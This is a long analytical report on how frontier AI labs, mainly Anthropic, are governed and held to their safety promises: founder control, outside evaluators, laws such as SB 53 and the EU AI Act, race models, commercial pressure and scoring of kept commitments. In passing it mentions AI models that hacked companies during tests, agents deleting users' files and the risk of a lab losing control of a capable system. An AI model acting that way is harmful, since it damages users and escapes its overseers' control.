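This structure protects a cautious decision by the founders. If they wanted to delay a model for a year, public shareholders could not outvote them, and the company has warned investors that it may make choices that lower the share price. The structure offers much less protection against a reckless decision by them, so anyone who wants a check on the founders' judgment has to rely on the trust.

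The trust has one narrow veto, over Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk. But the board could remove that veto by amending the scaling policy, which doesn't require the trust's consent.

### What a public benefit corporation owes the public

Anthropic, like OpenAI's business, is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

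In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, UC Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used Elon Musk's offer for Twitter to show the difference that being a public benefit corporation can make. Musk offered far more than advisers thought Twitter was worth, so its directors could hardly refuse, even if they thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations, Gadinis said. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told La Nación that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

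The balancing duty allows directors to choose caution but rarely forces them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and courts defer to directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest. A person harmed by a model cannot sue for breach of this duty, though other laws may help.

Anthropic's listing has made such a suit much easier to bring. Shareholders of a private company must together own 2% of its shares to sue, which would cost $40 billion at Anthropic's $2 trillion valuation. Shareholders of a listed company need only $2 million worth. A group of worried citizens could conceivably raise that much, but they would still have to convince a court that the directors had failed to balance the interests at all, or had balanced them in a way no sensible person would approve.

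### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of the shareholder votes. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking more independence from Google, including a separate legal structure, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

Google DeepMind's internal councils review its research and the risks of its models. The company has not published any rule that lets the councils halt a release against the wishes of Google's executives, and it is hard to identify anyone else who could. The councils may be influential in practice, but outsiders cannot check this and have no reason to assume that their influence would survive a serious dispute.

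Meta and xAI depend even more on one person. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta. Musk's SpaceX now owns xAI, and SpaceX's stock listing in June concentrated power in his hands, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Either man can stop a release, but nobody at his company can reliably make him.

Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have better structures than these three rivals, at least on paper. OpenAI's veto is more explicit, while Anthropic's trustees are more clearly separate from management. No public dispute has tested either arrangement as severely as the events of 2023 tested OpenAI's old board.

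### Evaluators inside the labs

On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators with access similar to that of employees. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic published its terms on 15 October in a post called *An update on independent evaluators*.

Anthropic gave six METR employees hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the network itself). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. Anthropic worries that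 evaluators who also work with other labs could leak architectural details, but says it will generally try to share those details when they matter enough.

Other evaluators get less. NDTV describes three levels of access:

| Level | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Material for a narrowly defined investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
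| Second | More information | Their findings without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third (METR) | Nearly what an employee sees | Much the same as the second level |

At the two higher levels, evaluators can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it hides. These publication rights were hard to agree on. Earlier the same week, according to NDTV, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic had then become more open in the negotiations.

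Critics still find the access too narrow. Mowshowitz considers the original pledges excellent but writes that the commitment "has not entirely survived contact with reality", because even a well-meaning lab has intellectual property to protect. But the information a lab protects can also matter for judging a model's risks. OpenAI had not yet presented its own plan when Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* covered Anthropic's announcement in October.

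The team may also be too small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. He said they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would leave some things unreviewed. The labs also choose their own evaluators and could pick lenient ones. METR at least takes no funding from AI companies, and it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic over whether AI was speeding up the company's research enough to cross a threshold.

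Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. The largest difference is that a bank examiner reports problems to an authority that can fine the bank or restrict its business, while METR can tell the public but cannot stop a release. Anthropic also grants METR's access voluntarily, so it could decline to renew it after a damaging report. Amodei now wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, which would make it harder for a lab to get rid of a critical one.

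### What the law enforces

Until 2026, a lab in the United States could usually break its own safety framework without breaking any law written for frontier AI. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework and comply with it. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 2027, and Illinois has given published frameworks legal force through SB 315.

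The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which includes writing a safety framework and carrying it out. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

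| Law | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

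The American fines are small for companies this large. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $1 million every 16 minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). A European fine of 3% of a year's revenue at that rate would be nearly $1 billion. The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and its powers to enforce these rules took effect in August 2026. Of the bodies discussed so far, the Commission comes closest to an outsider that can refuse a lab and survive, though it may know less about a model than the lab does and may act only after release.

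California's law mostly holds a lab to the framework it wrote for itself. The lab may weaken that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also bars the lab from retaliating against employees who work on serious risks when they report a danger, which gives the state a source of information that the lab does not control.

When labs have a legal duty to follow their own frameworks, stricter enforcement gives them more reason to promise only what they are already sure to do. Suppose a lab wants to achieve very strong security within a year but thinks it has only a 60% chance of success. If it commits to that goal in its legal framework, it runs a 40% risk of breaking the law. It can avoid the risk by leaving the goal out or putting it in a separate document.

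Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework meets the requirements of SB 53, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and can go beyond the law. Mowshowitz takes the separate documents as proof that the company will write one submission for the law and another "for real". He worries more generally that a lab could satisfy a reporting requirement without taking it seriously.

Keeping two documents can be reasonable, since the voluntary policy can then include ambitious goals that a cautious lawyer would delete from the other. But an assessor has to check which document contains a given promise, because a promise in the voluntary policy has less legal force. It still has some, since SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, wherever they appear. The law makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

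### Self-regulation in chemicals and nuclear power

Other dangerous industries have tried to police themselves, and researchers have measured the results. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, the main American chemical trade association adopted a program called Responsible Care. Members had to accept principles and codes on pollution, accidents and other hazards. For many years they assessed their own progress, without outside certification, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

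*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used federal records of toxic emissions to follow American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. It compared each company's emissions with those expected from plants of the same size and type. Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suspected that some companies had joined for the reputation and then done little, because they faced no penalty for doing so.

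Dirtier companies may have been more likely to join the program, which makes a simple comparison unreliable. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used a statistical method to try to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. They studied more than 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with similar plants outside the program. Over the same period, pollution across all the plants fell by about 4% a year.

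The program looks better on accidents. A companion study by the same two researchers found that membership cut the likelihood of an accident at a plant by roughly two-thirds. A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on people elsewhere. If so, voluntary programs can work when a failure seriously harms the company itself, and outside sanctions matter most when it doesn't.

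American nuclear operators built a much stricter system. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company running a nuclear plant joined. Its teams inspect and rate plants, then present the ratings at a meeting of the industry's chief executives, so a poor performer is embarrassed in front of its peers. A bad rating can also raise a plant's insurance costs. Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and judged it a considerable success. Unplanned automatic reactor shutdowns, a common sign of operating trouble, fell from an average of about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s.

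Those figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from INPO. Every operator belonged to it, so there were no non-members for comparison, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules over the same years.

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO needed the regulator to give its criticism weight. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing letter about its management, and the company's top executives soon left.

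The records of Responsible Care and INPO support the view that self-regulation works better when backed by sanctions, although two industries are a small sample. Amodei partly agrees, writing in a line quoted by Mowshowitz that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

The comparison with AI is weak in several ways. Chemical companies report their emissions every year and anyone can count reactor shutdowns, but no agreed measure shows whether a lab is getting closer to losing control of a model. Nuclear inspectors also examined a fairly stable technology, while a new AI model can make last year's tests obsolete. And an AI catastrophe would harm the lab along with everyone else, so its incentive to avoid one might be more like a company's incentive to prevent accidents than its incentive to reduce pollution. That incentive is weaker if the lab's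 leaders think a catastrophe is unlikely or expect a rival to cause one anyway.

Nuclear operators also faced less competition than AI labs do. In the 1980s most of them were electricity companies with a regional monopoly, so they did not lose customers to a competitor when a plant closed for repairs. This made it much easier for them to share information about their failures and accept delays than it would be for AI labs, which sell similar products to the same customers.

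## What competition does to a careful lab

Anthropic's founders can outvote every other shareholder, but they still have to compete. A lab's leaders may want another six months of testing but find that the delay would lose them customers and staff, and perhaps let a company they trust less take the lead. Researchers have built mathematical models of this kind of race, and even in a simple one, how cautious a lab can be depends partly on its rivals.

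### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. They describe each team with three numbers:

- Capability is how good the team is at building AI.
- Safety is the level of precaution the team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- Enmity is how much the team minds a rival succeeding, from 0 (it does not care who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

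Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the difference between them the lead. Armstrong and colleagues state the result for this case briefly, but the reasoning takes only a few steps:

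1. If the leader chooses safety level s, the rival can win only by setting its own safety just below s − lead.
2. Winning that way is worth just under s − lead to the rival, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster.
3. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − enmity) to the rival.
4. The rival therefore undercuts the leader when s − lead is greater than s × (1 − enmity), which simplifies to s being greater than lead ÷ enmity.

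The leader can raise its safety to lead ÷ enmity without tempting the rival to undercut it. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader chooses the smaller of 1 and lead ÷ enmity, which is the paper's formula.

| Lead | Leader's safety if enmity is 0.25 | If enmity is 0.5 | If enmity is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The rival would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.2 to win, but letting the leader win is already worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the rival, so it gains nothing by cutting. If the lead grows to 0.5, the leader can choose complete safety.

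Armstrong and colleagues assume that both teams have the same enmity, but only the rival's enmity affects how much safety the leader can maintain. Even a leader with no enmity toward its rival can maintain a safety level of only 0.4 if the rival's enmity is 0.5.

The leader's own attitude also affects whether it is willing to lose. Suppose the leader starts at complete safety, with the same lead of 0.2. The rival can win by choosing a safety level just under 0.8, and it prefers to, because winning is then worth almost 0.8 to it and losing only 0.5. The leader can get back in front by reducing its safety very slightly, which seems worthwhile because its AI would still be safer than the rival's. Each keeps cutting safety in response to the other until the leader reaches 0.4 and the rival 0.2.

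At every step the leader can truthfully say that the world is safer if it wins than if the rival does, yet the race ends with a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader had not responded to the rival's first cut in safety, it would have lost to a team with about a 20% chance of disaster. A leader with enmity below 0.5 would prefer that outcome, if it could make itself stop. With a larger lead of 0.4, staying in the race is better, because the leader wins at a safety level of 0.8, while a rival that won unopposed would be at about 0.6. The argument that a careful lab should stay at the frontier because it is safer than the next lab is therefore weakest when the two are close.

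Enmity here means disliking a rival's success, not fearing that the rival will have an accident. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His worry is what those states would do with AI that works. A lab that only thinks a competitor is careless has less reason to mind if the competitor succeeds.

The risk also depends on how many teams are racing and what they know about capabilities. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is 0.5. By the paper's formulas, the average risk of disaster is about 42% with two fully informed teams and about 67% with five. If two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the risk is zero, because cutting corners improves a team's chance of winning too little to justify the danger. Frontier labs publish their models' test scores, so they are much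 closer to the informed case. Openness about capabilities could therefore make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues do not model openness about precautions, which might reassure rivals.

### What later models add

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield treat caution as a collective action problem, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause commitment. They argue that labs can cooperate more easily when they trust one another, lose little if rivals fail to reciprocate, and gain little by exploiting a careful rival. Outside evaluators could help build trust, since a lab that knows its rival is being checked has less reason to suspect it of cutting corners.

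In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe study how the gap between the leader and the laggard in a race between states affects the risks they take. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a bigger lead is never more dangerous, because only the winner can cause a disaster. If a laggard's accident can be just as harmful as the winner's, a big lead has a drawback, because a competitor far behind may decide that it can catch up only by taking large risks.

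Trager, Dafoe and other colleagues examine a different problem in *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research* (2022). Better safety techniques can lead developers to take more risk, much as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. Suppose a model has a 4% chance of causing serious harm if a lab releases it at once, and a 1% chance if the lab tests it for six months first. The lab finds 4% unacceptable, so it tests. Then someone invents a technique that halves both risks. The lab may accept a 2% risk and skip the testing, which would raise the actual risk from 1% to 2%.

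That outcome is possible but far from certain. A technique that makes testing quicker or cheaper can have the opposite effect, because a lab then gives up less by being careful. When a lab announces a safety breakthrough, an assessor should ask whether the lab used it to release the same kind of model with less risk or a more dangerous kind sooner.

### How today's race differs

The model of Armstrong and colleagues has a single winner and one decisive moment, and so far the AI industry has had neither. None of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed ahead for long, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, and a lab in second place can still earn billions of dollars. Losing a round is therefore less serious than in the Armstrong model. But the labs also face the same choice about testing every few months, and a shortcut that caused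 no visible harm last time can become normal practice.

Some labs believe a decisive moment is coming, when AI systems will improve themselves and the leader will pull away. If they are right, the single-prize model may describe the next few years better than the last few. But the belief alone is enough for a lab to start acting as if there were a single prize.

The teams in the model also know exactly how dangerous their own systems are. Real labs have to guess, and a lab that underestimates the danger will be more willing to press ahead. The leading lab may therefore be ahead partly because it made the most optimistic guess. The model also assumes that every precaution puts a team at a disadvantage, although some precautions improve the product. A coding assistant that does not delete its users' files is both safer and easier to sell.

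For these reasons, the formula is unlikely to give a meaningful number for real labs. It is more useful as a guide to what to look for, such as how far ahead a lab is and how much speed it gives up for each precaution.

### Pressure from revenue and costs

Anthropic's prospectus describes the commercial pressure on a frontier lab in unusual detail. Its figures are more informative than its warnings, since any company going public lists many risks.

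More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter covered came from models less than six months old, TechCentral.ie reports. Anthropic would have kept some of that revenue if it had released the models later, because customers would have continued using the old ones. But Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that Anthropic told investors new models increase usage and therefore revenue, and described steady, overlapping launches as a natural part of being at the frontier. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. The company said his call mostly concerned future models able to fully automate AI research.

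Customers can leave easily. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and that neither had a long-term contract. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the leading paid models by about four months on average, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Given that average lag, a lab that held back a new model for four months might end up selling something customers could get almost free. The investment research company Morningstar estimates that the price of a given amount of AI text processing fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026, according to TechCentral.ie.

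Anthropic told investors that its safety measures could make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals who accept no such limits.

Anthropic's costs make delay even more expensive. Since late 2025 it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of the first half of 2026. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* notes that if demand falls short, Anthropic must still make many of these payments, however much capacity it uses. One of the largest arrangements, for up to $120.5 billion, is with SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's rival xAI. Hindustan Times puts the payments at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would owe SpaceX about $9.3 billion during a three-month delay, even if it had no new product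 to sell.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that slower growth than expected could leave Anthropic short of cash and raise the risk of default, because its income varies with use while many of these costs are fixed. That danger is not immediate. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Its reported loss of about $80 billion for those months came mostly from accounting charges linked to its rising value. The cash alone would cover the SpaceX payments for about three and a half years. Anthropic can therefore afford to delay a model by a few months, and it has postponed the start of training its next one until at least January 2027, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

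A long delay would be harder to reconcile with investors' expectations. Before the listing, shareholders hoped for a valuation above $2 trillion, based on a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue for 2028, Dagens PS reports. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, so it would have to roughly triple to meet that forecast. Growth had already slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. If he is right, falling slightly behind for a few months was enough to slow sales growth.

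Investors have little formal power over Anthropic, but they can pay less for its shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might do so because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the value of employees' stock, so it can influence founders whom nobody can outvote.

Competition also pushes labs towards one of the most dangerous capabilities. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. He is summarizing a long document, and Anthropic also says it wants limits on the process. If his reading is accurate, the company's commercial plan depends on the development that Amodei most wants to slow down.

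OpenAI has published no comparable list of risks. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 and has since postponed it until 2027, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI expressed concern that the late stages of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." More recently, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* mentioned reports that OpenAI was missing its internal revenue targets, which would put its managers under pressure even without public shareholders.

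Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, is in a much more comfortable financial position. In its annual report for 2024, Alphabet reported that more than 75% of its revenue came from online advertising, and its net income that year was about $100 billion. It could hold back a model for a year without endangering the company, whereas "substantially all" of Anthropic's revenue comes from AI. Alphabet may still decide not to wait, because people who put their questions to a rival's chatbot may stop using Google's search engine.

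### Incentives to be careful

Labs also have commercial reasons to take care, and some of the most direct come from business customers. CNA reports that nearly 12,000 organisations each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier. These organisations let AI agents write code and use their computers, so they suffer directly when an agent misbehaves. Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, said such failures could hurt investors through legal liability, higher security costs and damage to customers' trust. Anthropic told investors it believes the market will reward safe and trustworthy systems.

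The sales figures give only limited support for this belief. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, despite growing public concern about AI models that had hacked companies during tests. On Vercel, a platform that lets software developers choose among models, open models processed more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April, according to TechCentral.ie. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there, which means many customers will pay extra for its models. The figures don't show whether those customers are paying for safety or for better results.

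Some customers punish caution. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a national security risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Anthropic warned investors that other customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection as a result.

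Lawsuits can be effective when there is an identifiable victim. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month, though press coverage and pressure from regulators may also have contributed. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, about a third of its revenue that year, to authors whose books it had copied from pirate libraries. In both cases the people who sued could point to records of what the company or its product had done.

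Liability is a much weaker incentive when the possible damage exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion runs a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion a year, but the company can lose no more than its own value, so its expected loss is only $2 billion a year. On purely financial grounds, it should spend at most that much each year to remove the risk.

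Insurance can narrow this gap in other industries, because insurers charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them until they improve. CBS News reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Several insurers, including Great American and WR Berkley, have tried to avoid even much smaller AI risks by asking US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies, the Financial Times reported in November 2025. An insurer that excludes a risk gives the lab no financial reward for reducing it.

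Employees can pressure a lab by leaving, and a safety-focused lab may be especially vulnerable because it recruits people who care about safety. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, publicly agreed with his warning, according to Dagens PS. Amodei published his call for a slower pace four days later. The resignation may have prompted the essay, but Amodei may well have been planning it before Coxon left. Staff can also press a lab to be less cautious, as they did at OpenAI in 2023, when they had a financial stake in the chief executive's return.

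Fear of regulation gives each lab a reason to care how its rivals behave. Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any lab's frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping new rules for everyone, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This gives labs a reason to want common standards, but a weaker reason to spend more on their own precautions, since a rival's failure could bring the same consequences anyway. Asking for regulation is also risky. Anthropic told investors that its public positions on AI safety could provoke a political backlash.

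All these incentives depend on someone noticing the harm, tracing it to a lab and making the lab pay.

| Harm | Who suffers | Can they trace it to the lab? | Pressure on the lab to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent deletes a company's files | A paying customer | Yes, almost at once | Strong |
| A chatbot harms a vulnerable user | The user and their family | Often, from chat records | Moderate |
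| A model helps one of many criminals who attack hospitals | Patients with no link to the lab | Often not, since criminals can use several models | Weak |
| A lab loses control of a very capable system | Potentially everyone | Perhaps, but too late for penalties to matter | Little beyond the leaders' own fear of it |

A lab can therefore respond well to its customers and still neglect its worst risks. It might cut its agents' harmful mistakes by 90% because businesses demand it, while doing little to stop a foreign state from stealing its weights, a weakness no customer would notice until after the theft. Evidence that a lab's products are reliable is useful for judging everyday harms, but it is of little use for judging how the lab handles a rare catastrophe.

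### Signs that pressure is winning

Outsiders rarely hear a lab's internal arguments about money and time, but they can compare dates and documents, starting with how long the lab tests its models. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to examine a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That is a reasonable defence if the lab still runs all the old tests and adds new ones for new abilities. An assessor should ask for the list of tests as well as the number of days, and check whether outside testers had the final version of the model. It is more worrying if testing time shrinks whenever a rival has just launched something.

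The dates of threshold changes deserve the same attention. Anthropic narrowed its definition of the threshold for automating AI research a week before the date on which METR judged that the company had plausibly crossed it. Labs need to correct bad definitions, and some corrections will fall close to a release by chance. An assessor can apply the old definition to the new model. If the model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, the lab has avoided a duty by changing the text, whatever its motive. To remove doubt about its motive, a lab could announce each change months in advance or apply it only to models it has not begun to train.

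A lab may relax its standards without formally invoking an exception, which can make the change harder to spot. OpenAI's competitor clause required a public acknowledgement, but a lab can reach a similar result by citing low marginal risk in one assessment after another. An assessor should count how often a lab relies on that argument and check whether it ever tightens its safeguards again when the rival's model is no longer available or the rival improves its protections.

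## Which promises were kept, weakened or dropped

Competition gives every lab reasons to relax its promises, and the public record shows some occasions when labs have done so. Starting from the scandals makes broken promises look more common than they are, and starting from a lab's own account of its progress does the same for kept ones.

### How to code a track record

Assessors can avoid both mistakes by listing a lab's promises before they look up any outcomes. The list should cover every dated promise, including those in old versions of the lab's policies, pledges to governments, blog posts and testimony. Assessors copy the exact words of each promise and note the deadline or event that makes it binding. They then look up what the lab did and give each promise one of five marks.

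| Mark | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Kept | The lab did what it promised, on time |
| Kept late | The lab did it after the deadline, or after the point when people needed it |
| Weakened before it applied | The lab removed the promise, narrowed it or added conditions before it had to act |
| Broken | The promise applied in its original form and the lab did not do what it said |
| Impossible to verify | Outsiders cannot tell what the lab did |

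A promise that is not yet due stays on the list unmarked. If a promise has several parts, each part gets its own mark.

Assessors are most likely to misjudge promises that a lab weakened before they applied, because the lab can truthfully say that it complied with the policy in force at the time. Suppose a lab makes ten promises, keeps six, breaks one, and weakens three in the weeks before they would have applied. It kept 90% of its promises if the assessor uses the wording in force at the time, 86% (six of seven) if the assessor leaves out the three weakened promises, and 60% if the assessor uses the wording the lab first made public.

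Only the last figure helps someone decide whether to rely on the lab's next promise. People need promises for the times when the lab would rather do something else. A lab that rewrites its promises at those times could score 100% by the first method without ever doing anything it didn't want to do.

Some revisions are improvements, so the assessor should also record whether the lab announced the change, what the old wording would have required, and how soon it would have applied. Correcting a mistaken rule a year before it applies is different from deleting it the week before. Anthropic relaxed its ASL-3 rule on insiders only eight days before it released its first model under that standard.

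### The White House commitments

The best evidence on whether companies kept a complete list of promises comes from the eight voluntary AI commitments that the White House persuaded 15 companies to make in 2023. Apple joined in 2024. All 16 signed essentially the same text, so their records can be compared.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The three for protecting model weights are whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, has a program to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team counted only what the companies themselves had published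 by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%.

| Commitment | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 indicators | 80% | 83% | 77% | 67% | 53% |
| Attacking their own models to find dangers (red-teaming) | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| Sharing information about risks | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 53% |
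| Protecting model weights | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 23% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 100% | 71% | 86% | 71% | 64% |
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

The companies scored highest on marking AI-generated content, but their 92% average is inflated because half of them made no sound or image models and received full points automatically. The other half averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

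The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give an average of 17% for this commitment in their summary and 23% in their results, because they list the data analytics company Palantir at 0% in one place and 100% in the other. The commitment ranks last with either average.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its commitment, so a low score does not show that the company broke its word. If two labs limit access to their weights to the same small number of employees, but only one mentions this in a public document, only that lab gets the point. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish what they did, and a lab may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its weights. Most of the zeros on weight security therefore belong under "impossible to verify".

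High scores also need caution, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even where a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which they have reason to advertise anyway. The scores cannot show whether the commitments changed what any company did.

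Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after making a pledge, on what they have done about each part of it. They say a page where Anthropic matches its commitments to its actions is a good format, but they don't vouch for everything on it.

### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. This promise is unusually easy to check because it had a deadline and called for a public document.

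Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks or published one that month, and Meta released its own a week before the Paris summit. xAI published an eight-page draft on 10 February 2025, the day the summit opened. The draft covered only models that xAI had not yet begun to develop, and xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline in May and published its Risk Management Framework on 20 August, more than three months late and more than six months after the deadline set in Seoul.

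"Kept late" is the fairest rating. The draft applied to none of xAI's existing models, so it did very little of what a framework is for, although xAI could say that it met the first deadline.

xAI's framework does not seem to have changed much about how the company makes decisions. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies, found that xAI had not named anyone who decides whether to deploy a model and had not linked its protections to its thresholds. The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks. The institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026 and still treated the August 2025 text as xAI's current framework.

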